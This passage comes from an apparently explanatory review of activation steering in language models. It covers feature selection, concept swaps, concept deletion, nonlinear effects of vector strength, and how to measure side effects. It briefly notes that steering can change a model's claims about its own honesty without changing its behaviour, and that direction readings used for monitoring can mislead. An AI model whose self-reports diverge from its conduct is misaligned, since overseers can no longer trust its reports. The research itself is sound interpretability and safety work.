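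These results seem to put the best layers for steering later than Panickssery's and Raj's sweeps do, probably mainly because the output score tests whether a model immediately outputs one of 20 listed tokens. Corrigibility can't be reduced to a short list of words, so a middle-layer feature could affect it and still have an output score near zero. Steering may work better in late layers for introducing a word and in middle layers for changing how the model behaves.

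Selecting features by output score also improved steering on AxBench. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain over Wu's published scores. In their own tests, the gain over unselected features was smaller, with scores rising from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that poor labels were another reason for the weak autoencoder results. They relabelled features by checking which were active on Stack Exchange posts with tags such as "baseball". At layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B, steering with these features came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but did worse than prompting. Also using the output score to select features helped only modestly. Features that detect a topic across a whole post can therefore often produce it too, so the two roles overlap more than single-token scores suggest.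 However, they also chose the best strength separately for each feature, and their labels were simpler, which improved prompting as well.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding more top-ranked features didn't steadily improve steering, and that some sets with randomly chosen lower-ranked features did better than the top-ranked set.

### Swapping concepts in the workspace layers

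Adding a vector leaves the original concept in place, so the model may end up representing both. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues instead exchanged one concept for another in the workspace layers. If $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the J-lens vectors for the original and the new concept, they calculated the amounts $c_s$ and $c_t$ of each in the activation and swapped them:

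$$h \leftarrow h + (c_t - c_s)\,v_s + (c_s - c_t)\,v_t.$$

If an activation has 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", for example, the edit removes 4 units of "spider" and adds 4 of "ant". The rest of the activation stays the same. In the question about the animal that spins webs, the edit changed the model's answer from 8 legs to 6.

On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step like this one, the swap produced the intended new answer in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a harder test, the researchers checked whether one swap could redirect many tasks, as with France and China. They used 16 tasks about countries, months, animals and numbers, with 12 swaps per task. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 percent, and in 101 when the swap's strength was doubled. Swaps worked best for countries, which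 appeared strongly in the J-lens readings beforehand, and worst for number words, which appeared only weakly.

Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer. Replacing "spider" comes too late once the model has computed "eight". Layers within the workspace can also have different roles. In one task, the model needed the earlier J-lens vectors to avoid mentioning a concept and the later ones to name it.

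Even within a single layer, the easiest information to read isn't always the most useful to edit. Gurnee and colleagues split the direction for each intermediate concept into a part made up of J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it redirected the answer in 61 percent of trials, compared with 28 percent for swapping the remainder.

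Swaps didn't change some behaviour. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model answered questions about a Spanish passage, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in French. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A steering vector could also change what a model says about its honesty without making it more honest, so developers need to test the behaviour itself.

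### Deleting a concept

Removing a concept may require a later layer than adding one. The blog post *Causally Active, Not Decorative* (Henry, 2026) compared two places to disable concepts such as negation and deception: the layer where the concept differed most clearly from its opposite, and just after it, where the concept's direction had stopped rotating from layer to layer. The later place worked better in 304 of 442 combinations of model and concept (69 percent). In GPT-2 XL, disabling negation at the clearest layer left 59 percent of its original separation from its opposite, while disabling it at the next layer left 31 percent.

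This may be because a model builds up a concept over several layers, so later layers can add it again if a researcher deletes it at too early a layer. But this is one author's work, and the advantage didn't hold in Google's Gemma models, where the later place did better in only 44 percent of cases. None of the study's seven pre-registered predictions was confirmed without qualification. The figures also measure how well the concept remains separated from its opposite, which may not match changes in the model's text.

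Henry also reports that 76 percent of the combinations had more than one region where the concept formed. For steering, this means the layer with the clearest separation may not be the only one worth trying. The finding doesn't show that layers alternate between general and task-specific features, because a second region for one concept doesn't make its layers more useful across tasks.

### One vector for four tasks

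All these methods assume that a direction keeps its meaning when its strength changes. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, shows that this assumption can fail badly. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One task is writing with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steer towards different tasks, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

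A simple example shows how later layers can make this possible. Suppose they turn a vector's strength $\alpha$ into two signals:

$$A = \max(0,\alpha-1) - 3\max(0,\alpha-2), \qquad B = \max(0,\alpha-2).$$

At strength 1.5, $A$ is 0.5 and $B$ is 0, so the vector triggers only the first behaviour. At strength 2.5, $A$ is 0 and $B$ is 0.5, so it triggers only the second. Two vectors can interact in a similar way if a neuron has a threshold that neither reaches alone but both reach together. An edit made after the last layer passes through no more neurons, so increasing its strength only enlarges the same changes to the scores. The problem should therefore be worse for earlier edits, which pass through more nonlinear steps.

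Hewitt trained these vectors to behave strangely, and directions found in ordinary activations may not behave this way. Hewitt argues in response that nobody has defined which directions count as natural, and that the difference between two averages is also an odd object in a space with thousands of dimensions. The experiment doesn't rule out that many directions work as expected, and Hewitt accepts that some may. But it shows that a model's response at one strength doesn't guarantee its response at another.

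Ordinary vectors can also behave unexpectedly. Raj steered hallucination with a vector computed as a difference between averages. Without steering, an AI judge rated the models' free-form answers at 1.86 on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding the vector raised the score to about 2.08, but so did subtracting it, which should have lowered the score. The test had only 24 prompts and no human checked the ratings, so it is weaker evidence than Hewitt's experiment, but it tests a method that developers actually use.

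Developers should therefore trust a direction only at the layers, strengths and combinations they have tested. The same caution applies to neuron output vectors, which, according to Shone and Dunlap, steer about as well as trained methods. It also applies to monitoring, since a higher reading along a direction doesn't always mean more of the concept.

### What to measure

A developer first needs to measure how much the intended behaviour changes on examples not used to choose the vector, layer or strength. In Raj's tests, the gains averaged 0.125 on the data used for choosing and 0.124 on new data. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the gains depended on the vector's direction and not merely on disturbing the model. These tests used multiple-choice questions, so a developer also needs to test free-form answers, where steering worked well for sycophancy but not for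 hallucination. For refusal, only subtracting the vector worked as intended.

The second is the loss of other abilities. Raj set limits on how much accuracy could fall in three tests of knowledge and common sense, then checked the chosen settings on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 9 of 24 settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 did. Raising the limit to 5 points made little further difference. The low figure at 1 point may be partly due to the statistical test, which rejects a setting if its loss is uncertain.

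Steering within the limit still harmed performance outside those three tests. At the 3-point limit, it raised perplexity on ordinary text by 6.6 percent on average, and greater strengths raised it more. Accuracy on maths word problems fell by about 10 points on average, though the test had only 64 questions and the drop was clear in just 14 of 56 cases. Steering also made Llama 3.1 produce some answers that never ended, a failure that multiple-choice tests can't detect. Panickssery and colleagues found less harm in Llama 2, where the probability of the correct answer on a general knowledge test ranged from 0.57 to 0.65 under steering, compared with 0.63 without it.

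Steering one behaviour can also affect others, and the size of this effect depends on the layer. When Raj added vectors of the same relative strength at seven depths, each behaviour's vector affected the other behaviours most at a depth of about 0.42. The average effect was 0.036 there and 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths. That depth is close to the best layers for steering in three of the four models, so steering at the layers that give the most control may also cause the most unintended changes.

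It is therefore better to choose the layer and strength together, measuring both the benefit and the side effects. Raj chose the layer first, based only on the intended behaviour, and then looked for a strength with acceptable side effects. Suppose layer 13 improves the behaviour by 0.20 but lowers accuracy by 4 points, while layer 15 improves it by 0.17 and lowers accuracy by 1 point. Choosing the layer first would select layer 13, and the developer would then have to weaken the vector to meet a 3-point limit on lost accuracy. If that reduced the improvement to 0.12, layer 15 would have been the better choice.
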